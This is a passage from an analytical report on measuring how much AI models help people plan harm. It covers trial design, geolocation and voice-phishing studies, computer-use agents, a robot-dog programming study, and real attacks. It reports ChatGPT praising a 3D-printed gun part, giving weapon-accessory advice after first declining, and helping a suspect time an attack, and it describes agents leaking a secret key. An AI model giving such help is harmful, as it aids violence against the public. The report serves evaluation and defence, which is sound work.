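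| Group | Clumsy | Capable | Expected successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sent photographs | 40 | 10 | 29 of 50 | 58% |
| Sent none | 10 | 40 | 36 of 50 | 72% |

Photographs helped everyone who sent them, yet those people scored 14 points lower than people who sent none. The comparison can also make photographs look more helpful than they are, if the most diligent people send the most. Adjusting for skill would help only if the researchers could measure it well.

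Counting images also gives a blurred picture of a label the same weight as a clear photograph of the problem. To find out whether images help, researchers have to choose at random which participants can send them.

### YouTube and guidance through glasses

At the end of the trial, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI because participants divided their attention among several models, while YouTube counted as one resource. The rating also doesn't prove that the videos made participants more successful. Still, participants with access to the leading models kept going back to videos of someone doing the work.

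This suggests that the most useful missing modality may have been an output modality. The models could process a photograph of the novice's work but mostly replied in text. YouTube had no access to her work, but its videos showed her good technique. Hong and colleagues think demonstration may convey skills such as working without contamination better than written conversation does.

They point to augmented reality, which overlays instructions on the user's view, as one way to close the gap. One system they cite is LabOS, an AI "co-scientist" that sees a researcher's work and guides it through smart glasses. Glasses would address one of the problems at Los Alamos, because the camera faces wherever the wearer looks and nobody has to position it. They also leave both hands free. But the assistant could still interrupt too often or direct the wearer to a red button that doesn't exist.

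A useful trial would test whether novices succeed more often with the glasses than with a text assistant and YouTube on a nearby screen. The Active Site participants had laptops and phones, so their results provide little evidence for or against a benefit from hands-free guidance.

### Choosing a proxy task

Laboratory trials use proxy tasks because asking novices to make a weapon would be unethical. Romero-Severson and colleagues say a good proxy task should be safe, distinguish between the groups being compared, be typical of the work in the threat model, be divisible into segments, and be scored by objective measurements.

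The first and third properties are in tension. Hong and colleagues made their tasks safe partly by keeping them biologically unconnected, so that participants couldn't combine the products into anything dangerous. This was sensible, but it also removed the work of fitting the stages together, which may be among the hardest parts of a real project.

Choosing how hard to make the task is also a problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because a task that everyone finishes leaves no room for improvement. This works well if AI helps dramatically. If the benefit is modest, a very hard task produces too few successes in either group to compare them reliably, as happened in the Active Site trial.

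For 80% power and the usual two-sided 5% test, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group, but detecting a doubling from 25% to 50% takes only about 55. If the likely benefit is modest, a task that a quarter to a half of the control group can finish is usually a better choice than one that defeats nearly everybody.

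Dividing the task into steps also helps. If someone fails the first step, staff can give her a finished sample so that she can still try the second. The trial then tests the same people on every step, which shows where they fail and whether those who fail one step tend to fail the others.

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal significance tests make little sense for uplift, because people and circumstances vary too much. They would put more effort into watching what participants do. Their pilot partly supports this, since its most useful finding was probably the red button, which came from observation. But observers can't tell whether AI raises success 1.4-fold or not at all. Researchers running a trial large enough to answer that question can also observe the participants.

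### A trial that varies only the modality

A trial to measure the value of images and video needs three groups, all with the internet and the same AI model. The first group could only type, the second could also send photographs, and the third could also share live video. A fourth group with only the internet would show the model's total uplift, but isn't necessary for comparing modalities.

Everything else should stay the same, including the training, the time allowed and the form of the answers. If the video group heard spoken advice while the others read text, researchers could not separate the benefit of the camera from that of the voice.

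Using the same model for every group may put some at a disadvantage, because the best model for live video may not be the best for text. A planner would choose whichever product worked best, so a second comparison could give each group the strongest model available for its modality. This would measure what a camera adds in practice, while the first comparison would measure the effect of the camera itself.

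All participants could wear the same head-mounted camera, with the footage sent to the model only in the video group. Every group would then have the same amount of equipment to manage, and the researchers would have recordings of novices making mistakes in all three groups.

At least 40% of the AI group in the Active Site trial might have used images little or not at all, so the image group would need practice in taking useful photographs. The main analysis should still count everyone in their randomly assigned group, including those who never send a picture, because dropping them would bring back the problem of self-selection. Records of how often people used the camera could help explain a weak result.

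Trials should use tasks whose results could count against each of the competing views of tacit knowledge. Sandbrink's categories imply that images help most when mistakes are visible. An inexpensive first trial could use bicycle repair. Someone straightening a wheel can see the error, while adjusting a bearing depends on touch and choosing compatible parts mostly requires reading. If photographs helped equally with all three, that would count against Sandbrink's explanation. Later trials could use harmless laboratory tasks that differ in the same ways.

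Besides pass or fail, the trial should record the furthest step each person reached, how many attempts they made, and how often they followed wrong advice. The last measure would show whether live video prevents errors or just delivers bad instructions faster.

### How many people it would take

By the formula above, detecting a difference as large as the one in growing cells (55.3% against 68.8%) takes about 200 people per group, or 600 for three groups. The Active Site trial had 153 people in total. If each of the 600 attended 39 four-hour sessions, they would spend a total of 93,600 hours in the laboratory.

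Even 200 per group may be too few, because that difference came from comparing AI with no AI. Adding photographs to an assistant that already handles text would probably have a smaller effect.

| Success in one group | Success in the other | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55.3% | 68.8% | About 200 |
| 68.8% | 78.8% | About 300 |
| 68.8% | 73.8% | About 1,280 |

Comparing all three pairs of groups without raising the risk of a false positive requires about a third more participants. A trial this large is hard to imagine in a specialised laboratory, but short tasks would make it more realistic.

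Letting each person try more than one modality would further reduce the number of participants needed. A novice might repair one fault using typed text and another using photographs, in random order. Differences in skill between people would then matter less, because each person's results are compared with their own. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.4 between two of their tasks. With that correlation, about 120 people who each tried both modalities could detect the difference between 55.3% and 68.8%, compared with 400 people in separate groups.

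This works only if what someone learns in the first task doesn't help them much in the second. That is plausible for short, unrelated repairs but not for eight weeks of connected laboratory work. A sensible programme might begin with many short tasks, then run a smaller, longer trial on the kinds of task where photographs or video seemed to help.

### Keeping up with the models

No laboratory trial of novices with models released in 2026 seems to have been published. The available models changed even during the eight-week trial at Active Site, when participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the results came out about six months after the last session. Models have since scored higher on the virology test, but written and bench results have differed, so a higher score is a poor guide to how much novices would now achieve in the laboratory.

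Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running one or more large trials, identifying when AI helps or misleads people, and turning those moments into a benchmark of text, sound and video. Evaluators could then give each new model the footage from the minute before a novice made a mistake and check whether it would have warned her. Recordings can't replace trials with people, because a model's advice can change what a novice does next. But if a new model caught many more of the recorded mistakes than the model used in the original trial, that would be a good reason to run another laboratory trial.

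## Demonstrations outside the laboratory: places, voices, screens and machines

The trials at Los Alamos and Active Site tested whether AI systems helped people with laboratory work. These systems might also help a planner identify a place from a picture, phone a stranger, operate a computer or control a robot. Researchers have studied these abilities mostly through benchmarks and one-off demonstrations. Few of these studies have compared people who had the system with people who didn't.

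### Locating a picture

In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a street-level panorama from somewhere in the world and guess its location on a map. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the game to compare 23 models with some of its best players. The models could turn, zoom and move between Google Street View panoramas for up to 40 steps, without internet access. On 42 rounds from the 2023 and 2024 world finals, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the models, averaging 4,352 points out of 5,000. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770.

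GeoGuessr doesn't publish its scoring rule, so the team used a formula from earlier research and players' analyses. A guess $d$ kilometres from the true location earns

$$S(d) = 5000\,e^{-10d/14{,}917}$$

By this formula, Claude's average score corresponds to an error of 207 km and the finalists' to 70 km. These distances can be much larger than the typical error, because one very bad round lowers the average score. A player who was 20 km off in 41 of 42 rounds and scored nothing in the other would average 4,816 points. That corresponds to an error of 56 km, but her median error would be 20 km.

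The contest was also uneven. The finalists had one minute per round and a map to click on, while the models had far more time but had to state coordinates from memory. Taking the better of two human guesses also raises the human score. When Mao and colleagues stopped the models from moving and let them only look around from one spot, Claude's score rose to 4,646, equivalent to an error of about 110 km. Most of the other models they tested this way also improved, largely because they ran out of steps less often. Someone who has only a photograph can't move around the scene either, so the result suggests that this limit does little to reduce the best models' accuracy.

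*From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested models on single images from a worldwide set of street-level pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median error of 4.2 km, so half its guesses were at least that close, and it named the right country 92.4% of the time. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had a median error of 6.0 km but named the right city for only 41.7% of pictures, perhaps because a guess a few kilometres off can land in the next town. The test allowed no web tools or location data embedded in the image, according to *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), which used 6,152 pictures from the same set. A circle with a radius of 4.2 km covers 55 square kilometres, which is too large an area to identify an address. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be more precise.

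Famous landmarks inflate scores on tests like these. Suppose a model places 95% of landmark pictures within a kilometre, but only 10% of ordinary ones. It scores 44% if four pictures in ten show a landmark, and 10% if none do. Landmark pictures are also a poor measure of uplift, since anyone could identify most of them with an image search. Mao and colleagues chose 80 further locations themselves and left out any whose opening view showed a famous landmark. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,550 points on these, slightly more than on the championship rounds, so landmarks don't explain its score on those rounds.

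### Hints, baselines and real scouting

A planner often has a rough idea of where a picture was taken. *GeoContext* (2026) gave models a picture and a reference point near the true location. Counting only answers more specific than a city, the models' typical error was about 1 km when the picture contained legible clues and the reference point was 3 to 6 km away. When there were no such clues and the reference point was up to 3 km away, the models simply repeated the reference point, so their typical error was as large as its distance from the true location. A user who guessed wrong could therefore mistake the model's repetition of her guess for independent confirmation.

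How much a model helps depends heavily on the skill of the person who would otherwise do the work. In *GeoAgent* (2026), six undergraduates, ranging from beginners to experienced GeoGuessr players, had average errors between 1,720 and 3,751 km. The most accurate of them named the right city 4.3% of the time, and two small commercial models clearly outperformed that student. A model would help people like these a great deal, but it would give a champion little or no help.

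Neither comparison includes older software, which a planner could also use. *Where on Earth?* (2025) traces research on locating photographs by computer back to at least 2008, and the developers of PIGEON, a specialised tool, claimed some years ago that it outperformed the best GeoGuessr players. *GeoRC* (2026), a study conducted with the reigning world champion, reports that it is still unclear whether machines or experts are more accurate. It finds a larger gap in explanation, as the best model tested was worse than experts at pointing to the details behind a guess. General assistants may have added convenience more than accuracy, since a person can now ask for a location in the same conversation as other requests.

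Working out where a picture was taken is a small part of scouting, and a planner who has already chosen a place doesn't need to do it. Some of Mao and colleagues' other tasks are closer to what that planner would need. Models had to find, read or count objects near the starting point that weren't visible at first, and the best two got 35% right. The five models that were best at naming places identified the country in 82% to 89% of cases but the street in only 27% to 45%, or three to five of just 11 questions. More of the failures came from trouble working out where to go and what they had already looked at than from misreading the pictures.

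Street View panoramas cover public roads, and the images are often months or years old. A planner's own photographs might show an interior, where road markings and vegetation don't help identify the location. Neither source shows who will be there on a given day.

### Calls from AI voices

Vishing, or phishing by telephone, means tricking people into revealing information during a call. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built an automated caller from commercial components and tested it on 240 people recruited online. The system linked a speech recogniser, a text model and a speech synthesiser in sequence. Each participant played an employee of an invented company and was given made-up information, some of it sensitive. The system then phoned them and tried to get the information.

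Overall, 52% of participants disclosed something sensitive. The team had divided them into four groups by how explicit a warning they received, and disclosure fell from 77% with no warning to 33% with the strongest. About 68% found the conversation realistic. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

These rates are probably higher than they would be at a real company. The participants had nothing to lose by giving away fictional data, and some may have thought that cooperating with the caller was part of the exercise. The experiment also had no human callers, so it can't show whether a person with the same script would have done better. Its text model is now two years out of date.

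A much larger experiment did include human voices. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked how they would respond. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% complied. In the most effective kind, a relative in distress, up to 36% said they would or might comply. Listeners rated some AI voices about as highly as the human ones, and occasionally slightly higher.

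The 16.5% is much lower than Figueiredo and colleagues' 52%, but one number comes from people saying what they would do after hearing a stranger's call, and the other from people responding live in a role where the information wasn't their own. People are often wrong about how they would behave under pressure, and the error could go in either direction.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger at present is how little the calls cost. Their economic analysis suggests that a scam run by human callers loses money at American wages, while several AI voices make it viable. Low cost matters a great deal for fraud but less for the planning considered here, because a fraudster can call thousands of strangers and needs only a few to comply, while a planner usually wants a particular fact from a particular organisation. If each call has a 5% chance of success, a thousand calls to strangers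 produce about 50 successes. Ten calls to the staff of one building give a 40% chance of at least one success, or less if the first suspicious employee warns the others.

A planner might instead imitate someone the target knows. *It Really Worked!* recreated this with seven pairs of relatives or friends, using cloned voices and caller IDs the recipients trusted. Its 14 participants are enough to learn how such a call feels and what makes people doubt it, but far too few to estimate how often such calls would work.

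### Can people tell?

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 397 people to listen to short recorded conversations and decide whether one of the speakers was human. Listeners took the nine AI systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems mostly followed the conversation well, but their rhythm was too regular, their emotions were unconvincing and they rarely hesitated.

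Synthetic voices reading prepared scripts fooled listeners more often than most conversational systems did, so a scripted clip is a poor guide to how convincing a voice will be in conversation. However, the systems all date from 2025 or earlier, and the participants were playing a game in which they knew some voices were artificial. An employee answering the phone has no such warning and is busy with something else.

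People may be growing more suspicious of recorded voices without getting better at spotting fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people and compared them with results from 2021. Accuracy on genuine recordings had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy on fakes had hardly changed.

Recognising that a caller is a machine may not protect the person who answers. In Heiding and colleagues' study, the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed. Many businesses now use automated callers for ordinary purposes, so an employee could recognise the voice as artificial and still answer its questions.

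### Delay and interruptions

According to research reviewed in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), delays of less than a second feel fluid in conversation, and longer ones start to feel disruptive. Many systems are slower. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) found an average wait of 3.79 seconds in 200 recorded video conversations between people and AI agents, and the longest wait was more than half a minute.

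*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), from a freight company's AI laboratory, compared two cascades, which convert speech to text and back, with GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that processes speech directly. Looking something up with a tool added about a second of delay in all three systems, which was more than any difference in delay between them. The cascades' own software underestimated the listener's wait by 9% in one system and 22% in the other.

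With default settings, both cascades tended to stop talking when the other person made a small sound of acknowledgement. When a caller murmured "ok" while the agent was still speaking, one cascade recorded an agreed price in 3 of 15 calls and the other in 2 of 15. GPT-Live never did. These numbers are small and the laboratory presents them only as description, but they illustrate a kind of failure that a recording can't reveal.

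It remains unclear how much a pause reduces the chance of deceiving someone. Li, Gao and colleagues evened out the pauses in their recordings so that listeners couldn't use delay as a clue, and Heiding and colleagues' participants weren't in a live conversation. An evaluator could measure the effect fairly cheaply by having the same voice agent call consenting participants, with a random delay of zero, one or three seconds added before each reply.

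### Working through a screen

A computer-use agent works from screenshots and operates the computer by clicking, typing and issuing commands. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests such agents on 108 long tasks, most of them office, research or creative work. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by collecting receipts from an email account, matching them to bank charges and responding to a message that arrives halfway through. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

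The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, at about $72 per task. The same model had scored 83.5% on an improved version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks typically take people about two minutes. Task length seemed to be the main difficulty. The better models in the length analysis completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but no model completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The models handled individual actions well, but then forgot a constraint, missed a new message or guessed when they could have asked the user.

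In September 2026 OpenAI announced a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra. This looks like a leap from 20.6%, but the two numbers use different scoring rules. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the final state of the computer earns a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 according to how many it satisfies and how much each counts. For $N$ tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) writes the two measures as

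$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i = 1]$$

The binary measure gives no credit for an expense claim that is correct except for one missing receipt, while the partial measure gives most of the credit. Claude's 20.6% is a binary score and Astra's 72.6% is a partial score. The table lists both with other published results, including those of a Chinese model described in *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

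| Model | Set of tasks | Fully completed | Partial score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | All 108 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | All 108 | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | All 108 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | Not stated | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline set | Not given | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline set | Not given | 70.2% |
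| GPT-6 Astra | Offline set | Not given | 72.6% |

The closest comparison for Astra's 72.6% is therefore Claude's 54.8%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access, which number 82 according to *RSIAgent*. The 26 missing tasks could be easier or harder than the rest.

Astra's completion rate also can't be worked out from its partial score. It could have earned 72.6% on every task and completed none, or completed 59 of the 82 and earned almost nothing on the rest. The actual rate is presumably somewhere in between. In the table, GPT-5.5 and the slower configuration of Claude have nearly identical partial scores, but Claude completed over 40% more tasks. Small errors also matter far more under the binary rule. If an agent passes each of a task's 27 checkpoints 98% of the time, with independent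 errors, its average partial score is 98% but it completes only 58% of its tasks.

The binary measure is more relevant to a planner who wants to leave the agent unattended, while the partial measure is more relevant to one who will finish the job herself, if she can find the agent's mistakes.

### Harmful requests to screen agents

*OSWorld 2.0* includes some safety checks, but they only cover harm that the user didn't ask for. One agent published a project without noticing that it contained a secret access key. Another saw that the disk was nearly full and filled it anyway. OpenAI tests for this kind of harm with an internal benchmark built from tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on it was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

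A low failure rate here is good for ordinary users, but it doesn't show whether an agent would refuse a user who wants to cause harm. An agent that follows instructions carefully and avoids accidents might even be more useful to such a user. Results from chat don't show this either, because a harmful project on a screen can consist of many small steps that each look like office work.

A useful refusal test would give the agent the same harmful goal twice, once as a question and once as a task to carry out, along with a harmless task that needs similar steps. It would also record how far the agent got before refusing, because an agent that refuses at the ninth of ten steps has already done most of the task.

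### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether its Claude models could help people use an unfamiliar machine. Eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to get four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. The organisers randomly assigned four to a team with Claude and four to a team with only the internet. Both teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then had to write their own software to steer the robot, and finally had to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

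The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team believed some wrong information it found online and abandoned the easiest method. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, so the gap might otherwise have been larger. But the team without Claude was quicker at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's position. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

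With only two teams, the result is weak evidence about Claude's effect, because even if Claude made no difference, the team that had it would have had a 50% chance of being faster. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so one team was using a familiar tool while the other had just lost it. Anthropic acknowledges that the gap would probably be smaller among people less used to AI.

In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, though a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The model's times are averages over three trials.

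| Tasks | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five tasks that the model completed | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Fetching the ball autonomously | Did not finish | Did not finish | Did not finish |

The speed is striking because Opus 4.1, the model available in August 2025, couldn't do these tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, a person with no robotics knowledge could have had the robot connected and responding to commands before the earlier teams had properly started. This weakens one practical barrier to using robots, but the experiment didn't test calibrating laboratory equipment, which Olvera expects will still require experts.

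Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It steered the robot into position behind the ball, then pushed too clumsily to bring it back. People using the manufacturer's controller had managed this with some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and correcting the next push. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do it with more time and better supporting software, and one of their more experienced colleagues wrote a program that worked.

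Harmful work with a robot would often need more of this fine control. The robot dog also arrived assembled, with working software for walking and balancing, and pushing a beach ball takes little precision. Someone who wanted a robot to do skilled manual work would need one that can grip, feel resistance and recover from a slip. Connecting to the robot quickly would save that person time but wouldn't give the robot those abilities.

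### How much one success can show

A demonstration establishes that something can happen at least once, under the conditions of the demonstration. This is enough to refute a claim that it is impossible, but it says little about how often it would happen. If a system succeeds in all of $n$ independent attempts, the lowest success rate that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

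One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Three successes in three attempts, as in the robot trials, rule out only rates below 37%, and ten in ten rule out rates below 74%. A single published success is even weaker evidence, because groups that succeed are the most likely to publish a video. If 20 groups each try something that works 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them succeeds.

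The results also depend on the skill of the people involved. Skilled researchers built the automated caller and spent time refining it, and the people who programmed the robot dogs worked at an AI company. A novice with the same components might have failed. The need for expertise can disappear quickly once a company builds the ability into a product. This has happened with working out where a photograph was taken, which once needed specialised software.

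The gain over existing tools is usually the hardest part to establish, because demonstrations rarely include a comparison with them. For photographs, an evaluator could give volunteers ordinary pictures without landmarks. Half would use image search and online maps, and the other half would use the same tools plus a multimodal model. Counting how many pictures each group placed within a kilometre in ten minutes would measure uplift directly. For calls, the comparison group would be human callers with the same goal and the same consenting recipients. Both experiments would be harmless and would cost much less than eight weeks in a laboratory.

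Failed demonstrations need at least as much caution. A model can fail because the task is beyond it, or because it ran out of steps, lacked a tool or declined to guess. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.2 came near the bottom on locating places, but when it answered on the researchers' own locations, it averaged more points than GPT-5.4, one of the top models. Its low overall score came entirely from abstaining, though it may have answered only the easier questions. A planner could respond to an abstention by asking again.

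## What has been observed in real misuse

Real attacks have no comparison group, but they show what kinds of AI help people have sought. In the public cases, most of that help came through typed conversation. Two people also uploaded pictures to a chatbot before shootings. Generated images and video appear mainly in propaganda. An attacker in New Orleans scouted with smart glasses, but may not have used AI to do so.

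### Typed conversations

In January 2025 a military veteran used ChatGPT to help plan a bombing in Las Vegas, according to Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026). The article is part of an investigation that also covers alleged cases in Canada, Finland and elsewhere in the United States.

Three months later, authorities in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old inspired by the Islamic State. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a paper from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found violent fantasies and questions about explosives in his ChatGPT logs, but no imminent plot. It is unclear from public reports whether he got past the model's safeguards, and therefore what he learned.

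CSIS cites a charge sheet in which Indian investigators reportedly state that the suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build a weapon. The charge sheet is an accusation and, as CSIS quotes it, doesn't separate what he learned from each. The videos alone may have been enough, since participants in the Active Site laboratory trial rated YouTube above any single AI model.

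A chatbot can also offer companionship to someone planning violence. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested a man with a crossbow at Windsor Castle. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a companion chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. Hall, the UK's reviewer of terrorism law, has drawn attention to the case. A sympathetic stranger on an internet forum would be a fairer baseline here than a search engine, which doesn't offer companionship.

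### Pictures before a shooting in Florida

A student accused of killing two people in a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 has pleaded not guilty. The local prosecutor's office released more than 13,000 messages between him and ChatGPT, according to Florida Phoenix's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026). Mother Jones analysed the messages and found that he asked 19 questions about firearms and mass shootings in the three hours before the attack. He also uploaded pictures of a pistol and ammunition, and ChatGPT commented on how lethal the ammunition was and explained how the pistol worked.

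The pictures probably saved him little more than a short search. OpenAI says ChatGPT provided only publicly available information, according to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*. That may be true, but it doesn't account for how quickly he could get the information and ask follow-up questions. Violence prevention experts told Mother Jones that chatbots are far more efficient than ordinary searches for gathering tactical information. This is a professional judgement, and nobody has measured the difference in a case like this one.

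The suspect's typed question about when a campus building was busiest, which ChatGPT answered, may have mattered more than the pictures. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026) reports that state authorities also emphasised what ChatGPT told him about time and place. However, he studied at the university and could have learned when the building was busiest by observing it himself.

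The last question in the log, sent about three minutes before the attack, was about how to operate a shotgun. The gunman's shotgun then failed, and he used a pistol. The failure may have been unrelated to ChatGPT's answer.

### A photograph before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at a school. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes parts of her chat history. In September 2025 she sent ChatGPT a photograph of a gun part she had 3D-printed. ChatGPT complimented its look and how cleanly it had printed. About six weeks later the part was malfunctioning, and she described the fault in words. ChatGPT suggested a cause, asked for more details and offered further help.

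The photograph showed a part that had apparently come out well, not a failed step. The diagnosis relied on text alone, and the user evidently knew enough to describe the fault herself. A test with only written questions could therefore have covered the most useful exchange.

The reply to the photograph resembles the safety failures that Xiao and colleagues found, in which a model recognises what a picture shows but doesn't treat it as a risk. But her message also named the part, so the picture can't fully explain the failure. The safeguards were unreliable with text too. In December ChatGPT declined to advise her on a weapon accessory, citing safety, but then gave the advice.

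She may also have had human help. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an American accused of giving her advice and money during the six months before the attack. According to the criminal complaint, the two exchanged messages online every day. The accused has pleaded not guilty. If the charge is true, she got advice from at least one person as well as from ChatGPT, and that person could also pay for equipment.

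OpenAI disputes that its system played an important part and has asked a court to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the attack. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports two of its arguments: her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If it is true that no message mentioned the school, that is good evidence that ChatGPT didn't help her scout the building. The fall in use is weaker evidence, because three messages a day still add up to about 300 before the attack, and she got the advice about the accessory during this period.

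Outsiders may soon be able to check more of these claims. Such checks matter because Mother Jones relied partly on anonymous sources, and The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that an earlier article in the magazine did not describe its sources at all. On 3 December 2026, a US judge ordered the parties to file largely unredacted versions of the lawsuits by 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed them to redact one name and any operational instructions for making explosives or other weapons. This is sensible, but an expert would need any redacted instructions to judge whether ChatGPT's advice was correct and whether it went beyond what a search engine would find.

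A court judgment might not settle the question of uplift either. The lawsuits focus on OpenAI's decision not to alert the police after it closed the attacker's first account in June 2025. A court could find that OpenAI should have alerted the police even if she learned nothing from ChatGPT. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the lawsuits also allege that GPT-4o played a crucial role. That model dates from 2024, so the case is a poor guide to what current models could do with a photograph.

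### Generated pictures, video and voices

Islamic State supporters began using generative AI for propaganda images in about 2023, according to Broekaert and Clarke, who study the group's online networks. After the group attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters questioned whether their religion allowed such tools, and later videos blurred the presenter's face. Supporters have also used AI to produce chants, translate text and turn text into speech.

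These tools saved them the work of finding presenters and translators. CSIS adds that a synthetic narrator makes it harder for the authorities to identify the people behind a video. But none of this material directly helps anyone plan an attack. The Islamic State was also already skilled at online propaganda, and Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence that AI has increased its audience, its recruitment or the violence it inspires.

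It is also unclear how much of the work the organisation itself produces. CSIS attributes the bulletins to the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which has reportedly run AI training courses for its propagandists since 2023. Broekaert and Clarke attribute the bulletins to supporters, though they think official outlets have used AI for pictures and translation. In June 2025 the branch's magazine called using AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The magazine suggested using AI for purposes such as finding ideas for a modest fashion business, and gave no advice on using it to plan attacks.

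No cloned voices appear in the published accounts of the attacks above. Experiments suggest that AI callers can get people to reveal information, but an attacker who already knows the place may not need to trick anyone. The Florida suspect was a student at the university, and the Tumbler Ridge attack took place in the attacker's own small town.

### Smart glasses and drones

The man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted the French Quarter with smart glasses. The FBI said he recorded video with them, which requires only a camera. His use of the glasses would count as AI help if a model had identified places in the footage or answered his questions about it, but Broekaert and Clarke mention neither.

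A phone could have recorded the same streets, but the glasses left the attacker's hands free and may have attracted less attention, so the hardware may have helped him. He scouted with a wearable camera, but that is not evidence that multimodal AI helped. To find out whether AI helped in a future case, investigators would need to check the attacker's chat accounts as well as the glasses, because someone could record a place with any camera and ask a model about the footage later.

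It is also hard to tell how much AI has contributed to armed groups' use of drones. An al-Qaeda affiliate in Africa's Sahel region has drones with new abilities, which leads some researchers to suspect that it uses downloadable AI models to modify them. Broekaert and Clarke say this needs more evidence. Better training, ordinary software or outside help could also explain the improvement. In the discussions Broekaert and Clarke observed, Islamic State supporters suggested having chatbots write code for drones but shared no working code.

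### The argument from affordance theory

Some sceptics use affordance theory to argue that people overstate the danger. An affordance is something a tool allows a particular user to do, whether or not its designer intended it. A bicycle pump can inflate a football, but only if the user has the right needle and thinks to try it. A list of an AI model's features therefore doesn't show what terrorists can do with it.

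The sceptics conclude that generative AI makes some of terrorists' work more efficient, and that there is limited evidence that it makes attackers more capable. Chatbots are cheap and easy to use, at least where people have internet access, and they speed up translation, propaganda and research on targets. But terrorists could already scout remotely with online images, commercial tools and drones.

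They add that terrorists have historically adopted new means of communication early but kept to cheap, familiar weapons. The evidence so far broadly fits this pattern. Generated video has appeared in propaganda, and the attackers have mostly used conventional weapons.

The theory also covers false affordances, which are tools that seem to help but don't, such as the nonexistent red button at Los Alamos.

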